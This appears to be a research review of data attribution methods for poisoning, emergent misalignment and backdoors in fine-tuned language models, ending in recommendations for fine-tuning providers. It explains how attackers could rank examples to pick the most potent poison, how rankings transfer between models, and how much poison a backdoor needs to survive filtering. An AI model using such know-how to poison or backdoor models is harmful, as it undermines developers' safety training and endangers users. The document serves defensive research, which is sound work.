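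The activation method did worse further down its ranking. With about 230 benign examples, its list of likely harmful examples covered only 51% of the harmful data on Llama-2 and 16% on Mistral. The gradient-based methods covered 10% to 14%. When the data contained one backdoor trigger, they matched a triggered answer to a training example with the same trigger 72% to 82% of the time, but with five triggers the figure fell to between 16% and 43%.

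Li and colleagues offer three reasons. The first concerns damping, which makes an influence function divide the push in each direction by h + λ, where h is the curvature there and λ is the damping constant. If h is close to zero in nearly every direction, which they expect when training updates only a small adapter, the formula divides almost every push by the same λ. In matrix form:

(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/λ) I

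The curvature correction then has almost no effect, which would explain why methods with and without it performed similarly in their tests. But a few steep directions can change a ranking. With λ = 0.1, the formula divides a push by 0.1 where the curvature is zero and by 10.1 where it is 10. Two examples that overlap mainly in the steep direction would therefore get a much lower score with the correction than without it. In the later LoRIF tests on GPT-2 small, using curvature greatly improved predictions, which suggests that such directions matter in practice.

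Their second reason is that fine-tuning rarely reaches the settled state that the formula assumes. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated during training, while that of the activation method stayed high. Their third reason is that a change in weights need not match a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful data moved its weights about as far as fine-tuning on benign data did, yet the attack success rate rose to 91% with the harmful data and stayed below 1% with the benign data. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because they use the direction of the weight change as well as its size.

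The tests also use resemblance as a proxy for influence. An example can share a topic or trigger with an answer without contributing most to it, and an example that looks unrelated can still influence the answer. Retraining tests influence directly, and later studies that used it were more favourable to attribution. Paulo and colleagues could raise or lower misalignment by choosing which bad examples to train on. In all 75 pairs of language models in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), removing training sentences picked by influence reduced accuracy on grammar tests more than removing a matched random group did.

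In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2-type models, one on a full body of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it had probably learned it from the removed sentences, so an accurate attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

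The methods succeeded on average, but their results varied. For one pattern, in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The best figure was 35% for facts and 30% for words like "himself", although a plain keyword search found sentences with such words every time. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Someone who checks a ranking only for obvious matches would underestimate the relevance of such sentences.

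For two of the four grammatical patterns, Sindlinger and colleagues' ranking worked only when they compared a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one. Similarly, He and colleagues' gradient ranking needed refusals as well as harmful answers. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that scaling all gradients to the same length favoured very short fragments that only mentioned a relevant name. A version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction was the most consistent method, and gradient similarity was the weakest. These results come from training small models from scratch with a single random seed, so they are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a large model.

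### Borrowing a ranking from another model

Paulo and colleagues used gradient similarity to rank the same bad advice with different models, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative value that one tends to reverse the other. On advice about car maintenance, most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Training the same model with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so the choice of seed explains only part of the disagreement between models.

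A correlation between two estimates doesn't show whether either is right, so the researchers also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on data filtered with scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B. These scores usually separated more harmful examples from less harmful ones, but less well than OLMo's own scores did. For Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, too, each model's own scores generally worked best. Rankings from different models seem to match roughly on which examples are harmful but differ on which are most harmful. This difference matters most to an attacker who can add only a few poisoned examples and so uses only the top of the ranking.

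In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, choosing a surrogate from the same family did not reliably help. The best borrowed ranking for a Llama or Qwen model sometimes came from another family. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer also depended on the direction. The 14-billion-weight model's scores worked best on the 7-billion-weight model, but recovered only about half of the gap that the smaller model's own scores produced. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had earlier found a more consistent pattern, in which surrogates from the same architecture family worked well and others failed. However, they compared attribution scores, whereas Paulo and colleagues measured the behaviour of retrained models.

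Small models can be good surrogates for larger ones when the architecture and training are similar. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Changing the data generally affected a model with 57 million weights much as it affected one with 760 million, although the smaller model used 175 times less computing power. An even smaller model, trained with 370 times less computing power, was a poor guide on two of six tests. The researchers tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest network's outputs almost as well as its own scores did, but both predictions were weak, with correlations of about 0.2.

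### Easier and harder cases of transfer

He and colleagues tested transfer with harmless-looking data. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat to pick 100 examples from Alpaca, then fine-tuned three other models on the same examples. These are the attack success rates:

| Fine-tuned model | 100 random examples | Activation ranking | Gradient ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
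| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The selected examples did more damage than random ones in every model, but the advantage was smaller outside the model used to select them. For the activation ranking, it fell from 58 percentage points on Llama-2-7B to 15 on Gemma. Part of the decline occurred because random examples did more damage to the other models. The study also doesn't show how much better those models' own rankings would have been. The selected examples shared some visible features, such as a list format, which may affect many models in similar ways and so help the damage transfer.

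Reddy and colleagues had similar success using one model's ranking to defend others. They scored a large fine-tuning set with Qwen 3 0.6B and removed the 20% of examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. They then trained three larger models from different families on the rest. Compared with training on the full set, this reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from about 48% to 37% on Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% on Olmo 2 1B.

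The same researchers got much less consistent results on emergent misalignment. They asked whether the gradients of insecure code resembled those of the harmful answers that models gave after training on such code. They measured success as the chance that a random insecure example scored higher than a closely matched secure one, so 50% means no signal:

| Model that computed the gradients | Using its own harmful answers | Using the other model's harmful answers |
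|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 60.4% | 24.7% |
| Mistral 24B, original | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| Qwen 32B, original | 55.2% | 53.5% |

Changing the source of the harmful answers barely affected Mistral but reversed Qwen's ranking. Qwen's 24.7% is still informative, since reversing the ranking would separate the two kinds of code 75.3% of the time. But someone without labels or a retraining test would not know to reverse it. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, neither model gave a strong signal.

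Reddy and colleagues suggest that the indirect link from insecure code to unrelated harmful answers depends more on the model and its stage of training than a general loss of safety does. That is plausible, but the two experiments also measured different things. The jailbreak experiment used one model's ranking to train others, while the insecure-code experiment exchanged harmful answers between models without retraining any. Paulo and colleagues give stronger evidence that emergent misalignment transfers imperfectly, because they retrained models using scores computed on other models.

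### A surrogate or the real model

An attacker with access only to a surrogate model can therefore expect its ranking to help on average, but can't rely on the size of the gain. The ranking is most likely to transfer when the goal is a general loss of safety, but ordinary or openly harmful data can often achieve that without a ranking. For more specific goals, the examples ranked highest on the surrogate may be only moderately potent in the target. A customer can detect a poor ranking by testing the model the provider returns, but an outside contributor usually can't test before the developer trains on the data. All the language models in these transfer tests had open weights, so the results don't show how well a ranking would transfer to a leading commercial model.

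A defender with the real model avoids most of the loss from transfer. They can calculate scores with its weights, repeat the calculation with different seeds, and retrain without the suspicious examples to check the result. But access to the weights doesn't remove the other causes of failure. The insecure-code signal was weak before fine-tuning, so a provider screening an upload for this kind of harm may first have to run a trial fine-tune on it. Checking by retraining is also slow, and in Rosser and Lee's experiments it took more time and money than computing the rankings.

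## How well do the same tools help defenders?

Defenders can use attribution before training to screen a dataset, or after an incident to trace a bad answer to the examples that caused it. In tests on open models, screening a large fine-tuning set lowered the success of one jailbreak attack by 14% to 40%. Tracing removed some planted attacks almost completely and failed on others. When a reader can recognise the bad examples, a language model that reads the data often finds them more reliably than attribution does.

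### Screening a large fine-tuning set

In the largest test of screening, published in October 2026, Reddy and colleagues started with Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set of 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients most closely matched those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and called the result SafeTulu. Calculating the gradients for Tulu 3 took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu.

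They compared SafeTulu with removing a random 20% and with removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe. These are the success rates of GCG, an automated attack that adds text to a harmful request to make the model comply:

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Judge's 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
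| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The researchers' figure of "up to 22%" is the relative reduction for the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative reduction, 40%, but its rate was low to begin with, so it fell by only 4.7 points. Random removal produced two of those points, and the judge came within 1.7 points of SafeTulu. The advantage of gradients was therefore clearest on the smallest models.

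SafeTulu also helped against ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful request gradually over a conversation. Success rates fell by 3 to 7 points, but the attack still worked on more than a third of the harmful requests for every model.

The filter did little harm to the models' other abilities. Reddy and colleagues tested general knowledge, instruction following, programming, medicine and two kinds of maths. On the Llama and Olmo models, no score fell by more than one percentage point. The Qwen model improved on all six tests, but only part of the improvement was due to the filter. Its largest gain was 8.9 points on instruction following, where removing data at random gave a gain of 8.0. Refusals of harmless requests changed by less than four points, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more of everything.

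### Removing too much

Removing more training data can make a filter less effective. When Reddy and colleagues filtered the data before training Llama 3.2 1B, GCG's success rate fell from 38.0% with no filtering to 33.7% with 10% of the data removed and 30.3% with 20% removed, but rose to 39.0% with 40% removed. The judge did best at 10% removal, where the success rate was 35.0%, and at 40% removal the rate was 43.0%.

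The researchers suggest that both methods eventually start to remove examples that support safety. The removed data fit this explanation. The gradient filter removed about 40% of the examples in two parts of Tulu 3 that teach models how to handle harmful requests, twice its overall removal rate. One of the removed examples that the researchers show is a plain refusal. A refusal is about the same topic as the harmful answer it replaces, so the two may have partly similar gradients.

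The ranking by He and colleagues should avoid this mistake because it subtracts the gradients of refusals. But when Reddy and colleagues filtered Tulu 3 with it, GCG's success rate fell by only about one to three points on three of the four models and rose slightly on Olmo. This may be because the older method compares each example with a single average harmful answer, whereas SafeTulu's filter groups the harmful answers into clusters and compares each example with the closest cluster.

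The gradient filter responded to something other than visible content. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three maths collections, while the gradient filter removed 7.9% of one and 19.4% of another. Among maths problems that involve running code, the gradient filter more often removed examples in which a program had failed. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they did not test whether failed programs themselves weaken safety.

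Even a good filter leaves much of the damage in place. *DataShield* found that removing a fifth of the data still left models far less safe than they were before fine-tuning.

### Screening preference data

After ordinary fine-tuning, developers often train a model on preference data, which consists of prompts that each have two answers, one marked as better. This makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes an attempt to find the cause of a fault that arose at this stage without any attacker.

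The fault was in OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it complied if the request came with an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed this change and built a probe from the difference between the later model's harmful answers and the earlier model's refusals. They then scored each of the 378,000 preference pairs:

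score = cos(v, a(p, y⁺) − a(p, y⁻))

Here v is the probe's direction, p is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, and a gives the earlier model's average activations for an answer. The score resembles Projection Difference but uses the rejected answer in place of the answer the model would have given. A high score means training on the pair rewards the kind of change the researchers want to prevent.

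Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining lowered the rate of harmful answers by 63% compared with training on all of it. Scores for maths, instruction following and refusal of harmless requests did not get worse. Many of the high-scoring pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal, so the researchers also tried swapping the two labels instead of deleting the pairs. This lowered the rate by 78% but slightly reduced the maths score.

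The ranking also helped identify bad sources. Twenty language models had generated the answers in the dataset, and dropping the data from the four worst lowered the rate of harmful answers by 84%. A provider that can trace its data to suppliers may therefore do better by removing all of a bad supplier's data than by judging each example separately.

The probe did better than both a language-model judge and a gradient method adapted from LESS when 30,000 pairs were removed, but worse than both when the fewest pairs were removed. Once the probe was built, using it to score the dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. Gradients can cost much less, though. At the same hourly price, Reddy and colleagues' calculation for 939,343 examples would cost about $20, because they used a much smaller model and only its last few layers.

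Goodfire's researchers also had an advantage over a provider screening a new upload, because they already knew which fault to look for and had a model that showed it. The comparison between the probe and the judge partly reflects how precisely each represented that fault, since the judge rated the answers for toxicity in general.

### Why removing most of the bad data may not be enough

A filter can find most of the bad examples and still leave a harmful training set. Rosser and Lee's mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign conversations makes this easy to calculate. Each method removed 6,000 examples, so the model retrained on the 6,000 that remained. EK-FAC found 4,249 of the bad examples and missed 1,751:

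share of bad data after filtering = 1,751 / 6,000 = 29%

Filtering that found 71% of the bad examples reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.72% to 12.15%, a drop of only about a third. Random removal reduced it by about a quarter. The language-model judge missed 163 bad examples, or 2.7% of the remaining data, but the model retrained on that data gave no misaligned answers.

Harm probably doesn't rise in proportion to the share of bad data. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong health advice misaligned GPT-4o once it made up 25% of the data. If financial advice works the same way, the 29% that EK-FAC left would be enough to cause harm. The probe left 24%, and the model retrained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers only 2.65% of the time.

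Comparing activations left more bad examples in the data than EK-FAC did but resulted in only half as much misalignment, so the amount of bad data does not fully explain the misalignment.

For a backdoor, the number of remaining examples can matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues showed. If a backdoor needs q poisoned examples to work and the dataset contains k of them, a filter has to catch more than this share:

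1 − q/k

If a training set contains 1,000 poisoned examples and the backdoor needs 250 to work, a filter must remove more than 75% of them to prevent it. A filter that removes 71% leaves 290, and the backdoor would probably still work. Defenders don't know in advance how many examples are poisoned or how many the backdoor needs, so they can't be sure that a high detection rate is enough without testing the retrained model.

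Bad examples are also much rarer in most datasets than in this test. EK-FAC removed 29% of the benign conversations to find 71% of the bad advice. At those rates, filtering a dataset of 100,000 examples with 100 bad ones would remove about 29,000 benign examples and leave 29 bad ones. At the judge's error rates, filtering would remove about 2,700 benign examples and leave three bad ones. Actual error rates would depend on the data and the defender's threshold, but a tool that looks useful on a balanced mixture may be impractical on a real upload.

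### When a judge does better than attribution

A judge has the advantage when the harm is visible in the text and the defender can describe it, as with Rosser and Lee's financial advice and the career advice that WildGuard sorted almost perfectly in Paulo and colleagues' study. In both cases the defender wanted to know which examples were bad, and a judge can tell that by reading them, without knowing how training on them would change the model.

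Attribution is more useful when an example looks harmless or when the judge's instructions describe the wrong kind of example. On Tulu 3, which contains little openly harmful text, the judge's filter hardly changed GCG's success rate on the three smallest models. The judge's instructions covered many kinds of unsafe content, from profanity to medical advice without a disclaimer, but an ordinary helpful answer that weakens a model's refusals would match none of them.

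Judges are simple to set up but not always cheap. In Rosser and Lee's main experiments, which scored about 25,000 examples for several behaviours, the judge cost more than any other method because a large commercial model read every example. EK-FAC came second, at about two hours on eight H200 graphics processors. A small open classifier such as WildGuard would cost much less, and a provider can reuse its labels for every model, whereas gradients depend on the model that produced them.

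### Tracing an attack after an incident

After a model misbehaves, the defender can start from a specific bad output. A poisoned example should have a strong influence on that output, but standard scores often miss that influence. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traced this failure to how well models learn poisoned data.

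An example's gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in its label. In a two-class classifier, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. The factor is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, which is 500 times smaller. Poisoned examples often share an obvious feature, such as a trigger, so the model soon becomes confident in their labels. By the end of training, each one has a tiny gradient and a low influence score, even though together they caused the behaviour.

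Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before comparing it with the gradient of the bad output, and to add up the results over several checkpoints:

score(z) = sum over checkpoints of step size × cos(∇L(z), ∇L(bad output))

The corrected version of TracIn uses cosine similarity in place of the dot product. In an easy test, the researchers added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 pictures of frogs and aeroplanes. They then used each method to rank the training images by how much they had led the model to call a new zero an aeroplane. On a measure where a perfect ranking scores 1, influence functions scored 0.03, the checkpoint version of TracIn 0.31 and the corrected version 0.98. The correction can cause other errors. Sindlinger and colleagues found that scaling gradients to equal length favoured very short texts.

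The same scores can reveal which input an attacker targeted, even before anyone reports a problem. A model's prediction for an ordinary input depends weakly on many training examples, while its prediction for a targeted input depends on an unusual number of very influential ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked inputs by how far their strongest influences stood out from the rest. They tested this on four published attacks, two on images, one on speech and one on film reviews. The true targets ranked at or near the top in three of the attacks and usually ranked first in the fourth, which was one of the image attacks. The defender still has to supply a list of inputs to check.

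After finding a target, the researchers removed the training examples with abnormally high influence, retrained the model and repeated the process until the target's label changed. The film-review attack hid 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000 clean ones. The procedure removed 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean data without lowering accuracy.

The procedure stops only when the attack on the chosen target has failed, so the success rate on that target necessarily fell to zero in all four cases. Other inputs with the same trigger are a better test. After the researchers cleaned the data using a single target, the speech attack's overall success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% and the image backdoor's from 90.5% to 11.9%. All the models were classifiers, and the text model had only 125 million weights.

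### Poison that EK-FAC missed

EK-FAC is much less reliable for tracing poisoned data than its use on large language models might suggest. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether EK-FAC could find the poisoned training images responsible for a single misclassified image. They used three attacks, including gradient matching, on two datasets of 50,000 images. They counted a defence as successful if the attack worked less than 5% of the time after they removed the flagged images and retrained the model. EK-FAC succeeded in three of the six cases.

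It also flagged many clean images. At most 3.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In a test with 500 poisoned images that carried a faint pattern, it found all of them but flagged about 17,000 images in total, a third of the dataset (2.9% precision).

The researchers' own method, Δ-Influence, starts from the same scores but measures how they change. It pairs the misclassified image with a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours the image, and recalculates each training image's influence. A poisoned image's influence consistently drops, because the change breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, while a clean image's influence shifts in no consistent direction. The method flags images whose influence drops sharply under most of the changes. It stopped the attack in all six cases, and in the test with the faint pattern it flagged fewer than 4,000 images.

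The experiments also show that the amount of poison a defender must remove can vary widely between attacks. The backdoor with the faint pattern survived unless the researchers removed nearly all of the poison. Against gradient matching on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the 500 altered images, but removing them stopped the attack. When the researchers removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. The detected images had carried the whole effect, so a defender who judged Δ-Influence by its detection rate would have underestimated it.

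Tracing is more precise when defenders have more bad outputs to work from. On a dataset of larger images, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five. Starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image was less reliable, and on CIFAR-10 it left the gradient-matching attack fully effective.

### Tracing poison in language models

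*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) applied a similar idea to the attack of Wan and colleagues, in which a chosen name makes a model judge a text as positive. Reversing the meaning of a test sentence should reverse an ordinary training example's influence on it. A poisoned example's influence should stay much the same, because it depends on the name rather than the meaning.

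The method flagged 653 examples when it used one way of reversing sentences, and 23 of them (3.5%) were poisoned. Li then combined six ways of changing sentences and tested the method on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, 3.3% of which were poisoned. One way of combining the results found all the poisoned sentences, which made up 66% of those it flagged. A stricter way found 91% of the poisoned sentences with no false alarms. The two experiments appear to use different data, so they don't show exactly how much the combination helped.

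The language models were also small, and the attack on the main one was weak, raising the share of positive judgements from 62.1% to only 64.4%. Memory limits ruled out the combined method on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. A simple threshold found all the poison there, but it flagged about 85% of the data. Only 5.9% of the flagged examples were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

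Li's tests offer some support for Hammoudeh and Lowd's explanation. Wan and colleagues had proposed removing the examples with the highest loss, but Li found no poisoned examples among the 1,000 with the highest loss.

For larger models, the best results come from methods that use activations. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed a small number of harmful or backdoored examples into ordinary fine-tuning data for three models with seven or eight billion weights. They represented each example by its activations at the end of the prompt and the gradient showing how those activations would have to change to produce the first token of the answer. They then ranked training examples by how closely they matched a bad output.

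The researchers had planted at least 98% of the top 100 examples in these rankings. For LESS, the best of the methods that use gradients of the weights, the share was 43% to 56% for harmful data and at most 10% for backdoors. The test suits a method based on resemblance, because triggered prompts look alike. Such a method is enough for a defender who wants to find the rest of a planted set. But the test provides little evidence about cases such as emergent misalignment, where the harmful answers look nothing like the data that caused them.

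### Auditing a model without its training data

Tracing requires the training data, which people who buy or download a finished model usually don't have. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) audits models using only their outputs and those of the original model before fine-tuning. It looks for the attack from *PoisonForge*, which makes a model insert chosen content whenever it performs a particular task.

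The audit compares the original and fine-tuned models' next-token predictions on 141 candidate tasks and picks the three tasks where they differ most. It then searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original model's. The attack succeeded at least 60% of the time in 53 of 108 poisoned Llama models, and the audit named the correct task for 45 of those. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

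The audit was less useful against weaker attacks and identified the correct task for only 56 of the 108 models overall. It also depends on having the poisoned task on its list of candidates. When the researchers left that task off, the audit classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. A successful audit identifies what the model has learned but not which training examples are responsible, so a provider would still need attribution or a text search to clean the data.

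### Manipulated scores

Attribution scores are less trustworthy when someone has a reason to distort them. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) studied a dishonest developer who trains a model so that chosen examples appear more influential than they should. For simple classifiers built on image features, this worked for up to 94% of the chosen examples, and for up to 88% when accuracy was allowed to fall by no more than three percentage points. They also proved that the scores of some examples cannot be manipulated in this way, whatever model the developer trains.

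People who supply data can distort scores too. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considered a scheme that pays suppliers according to their data's measured influence. In tests on image classification and text generation, dishonest suppliers increased their own pay by 185% to 643%. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) found that people who could see only an image classifier's outputs could manipulate memorization scores, which estimate how much a model's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example.

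These studies mainly concern making data look more influential, but a poisoner would want it to look less influential, so the studies don't show that someone could hide poison in a language model's fine-tuning set. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested that threat more directly, on classifiers, and report that their method still worked against an attacker who designed the poison to avoid it. The dishonest developer in Yadav and colleagues' study is a threat to an outside auditor who has to accept a developer's model and scores, but not to a provider that trains the model and calculates the scores itself.

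## What should API providers and tool makers restrict?

Companies that sell fine-tuning can best prevent poisoning by testing each tuned model before release and by screening training data for its likely effect on the model as well as its content. Ordinary customers lose little if these companies withhold gradients and activations, but doing so helps only to the extent that rankings of training examples computed on open models work poorly on the company's own model. Tool makers have most reason to withhold lists of examples scored for their influence on harmful behaviour. Withholding the code would probably hinder defenders more than attackers.

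### Who can fine-tune a commercial model

OpenAI is closing, in stages, the fine-tuning service that hosted several of the poisoning experiments. *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is retiring, gives the dates. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On July 2, OpenAI also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new models until January 6, 2027, and existing ones will work until OpenAI retires their base models. The list gives no reason for the closure, so it is not evidence of a safety decision.

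Closing a service stops all attacks by its customers, but it also stops all legitimate use. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer asked whether the money and computing spent on a tuned model would be wasted once its base model was shut down.

Claude's API does not offer fine-tuning either, although Anthropic invites interested customers to ask their contact at the company. However, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened tuning of one small Claude model to its customers, according to its *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024). Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, also lets customers tune several of Amazon's own Nova models, according to AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Google offers tuning for its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models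 by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples.

To tune a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, a customer needs a subscription and the person doing the tuning needs a particular user role, according to Microsoft. The role lets an organisation decide which of its staff can tune models, but it gives Microsoft no information about what the organisation intends to do.

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker trains open-weight models with from one billion to more than a trillion weights. Customers write the training procedure, and the company runs it on its own hardware. Customers can then download the tuned weights and use them anywhere. By contrast, Microsoft's customers cannot download models they tune for its serverless service, in which Microsoft runs the model for them.

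### Checks on the training data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, describes one check before training and another after it. The first screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the harmful content exceeds a set severity level, the job fails and Microsoft names the categories responsible. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

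A content check is an easy way to stop crude attacks, but it can fail when used alone. Stanford HAI (2024) describes researchers who weakened a model's safety training with data that moderation tools did not flag.

Screening by effect addresses this gap. Zhang and colleagues' filter in *DataShield* needs only 100 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer and a refusal, and calculates no gradients, so a provider could run it on each upload without a trial fine-tune. Results depend heavily on the choice of filter, though. *DataShield* compared five filters, using each to remove a fifth of the Alpaca data before tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting models gave harmful answers to between 33% and 58% of test requests, compared with 62% without filtering.

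The Alpaca data, which no attacker wrote, illustrates the main drawback of this control. A provider that deleted the riskiest fifth of every upload would mostly delete honest customers' work, and those customers would get a model trained on only part of the data they supplied. A high score is better used as a reason to test the finished model more thoroughly.

The provider could also keep the existing data unchanged and add examples of refusals. This sharply reduced the harm in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but it helped much less when the harmful examples contained a trigger.

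Neither kind of screening is likely to catch everything. Some harms, such as emergent misalignment from insecure code, may show up only in a trial fine-tune. Trial runs cost too much to do for every customer, but a provider could reserve them for uploads that look risky or models that will have access to sensitive systems.

A minimum dataset size offers no protection. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at ten examples, and ten were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A higher minimum would probably not have helped, since Bowen and colleagues' harmful examples still did damage in a dataset of 5,000.

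### Testing the finished model

Testing the finished model can catch a loss of safety whatever caused it, including an attack that used no attribution. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm, sexual content and advice on illegal acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if harmful answers are too common. Google Cloud's guide describes no safety check on the data or the model, but Google may run checks that the guide does not mention.

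Two checks protect a service better than one only if they miss different attacks. If each catches half of all attacks, a quarter will get past both when their errors are unrelated, but half will when they miss the same attacks. Microsoft's checks on the data and the model screen for the same four kinds of harm, so their errors are probably related. Neither is designed to detect a model that writes insecure code or leaks a user's credentials.

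Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their survey of fine-tuning security. In their experiments, defences built for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success also depended on the model.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the number. Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary conversations. The models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of standard questions, so a provider that asked 200 such questions would expect fewer than one bad answer. When the questions asked for answers in a format resembling the training data, the rate reached 25%, or about 50 in 200. Providers have the customer's data, so they can write test questions in the same style.

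This would still miss a trigger that the provider did not think to include. Comparing the tuned model with the original over many tasks, as Sun and colleagues do in their audit, can reveal some planted behaviours even if the provider does not know the trigger. However, the provider needs a long list of tasks and has to add to it regularly.

Some services, including OpenAI's, let customers use intermediate versions of a model saved during training. Providers should test these versions as well as the final model, because the effect of poisoned data can fade as training on clean data continues.

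These tests can delay honest customers or block them by mistake. A company making a tool for crime writers or content moderators may have a good reason to train on violent text, and its model could fail a general test of violence. OpenAI and Microsoft tell customers which categories failed, and Microsoft does not charge for a training run whose model it blocks. These policies are fair to someone who made a mistake, but naming the failed categories also gives an attacker some information about the test. Providers could keep naming the category while withholding the test questions, and have a person review accounts that fail repeatedly.

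### Gradients, activations and reported losses

Fine-tuning services differ in how much they reveal about training:

| Service | Measurements the customer receives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss and token accuracy on validation data, for each saved version of the model |
| Google Cloud | Loss, token accuracy and number of predicted tokens, during training |
| Amazon Bedrock | Loss and perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the text) at each step |
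| Tinker | Total loss and the log-probability of each training token |

The entry for Bedrock comes from AWS documentation, and the one for Tinker from Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*. None of the four lists gradients or activations among these measurements. Tinker calculates gradients on its servers and uses them to update the model, even when customers supply their own loss function. But customers can download the weights they have trained, so they could calculate gradients and activations on their own hardware.

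If the provider of a closed model withholds gradients and activations, a customer who intends to attack the model can't use it to rank examples. Most customers lose nothing, because they never use either. The exceptions are researchers and customers with a faulty model. For example, a company whose support chatbot starts giving wrong refund advice could use attribution to find the examples responsible.

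The provider could run attribution on the customer's behalf. For wrong facts or unwanted formatting, it can safely return the whole ranking. For harmful behaviour, someone could also use the ranking to find the most potent examples, and making the scores less precise would not prevent this. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the top tenth of a ranking was much more potent than a random tenth, so knowing only which tenth each example belonged to would provide most of the useful information.

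A provider investigating harmful behaviour could remove the suspect examples itself, or name the supplier they came from, instead of showing the customer individual scores. Goodfire's researchers got their largest improvement by dropping whole sources, so the customer might lose little without those scores.

Reporting losses more coarsely would achieve less. The average loss over a dataset does not show which examples are potent, and Paulo and colleagues could learn little or nothing about an example's influence even from its individual loss. Customers also need loss figures to notice overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns. OpenAI keeps intermediate versions of each model partly for that reason.

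Token probabilities are more informative than an average loss because they can reveal small changes that don't yet appear in a written answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *API Reference* includes an option to return them for the words of a prompt, along with the most likely alternatives. A provider of a closed model could limit this output to customers who explain why they need it. Such a limit would only inconvenience honest users if anyone can download the model.

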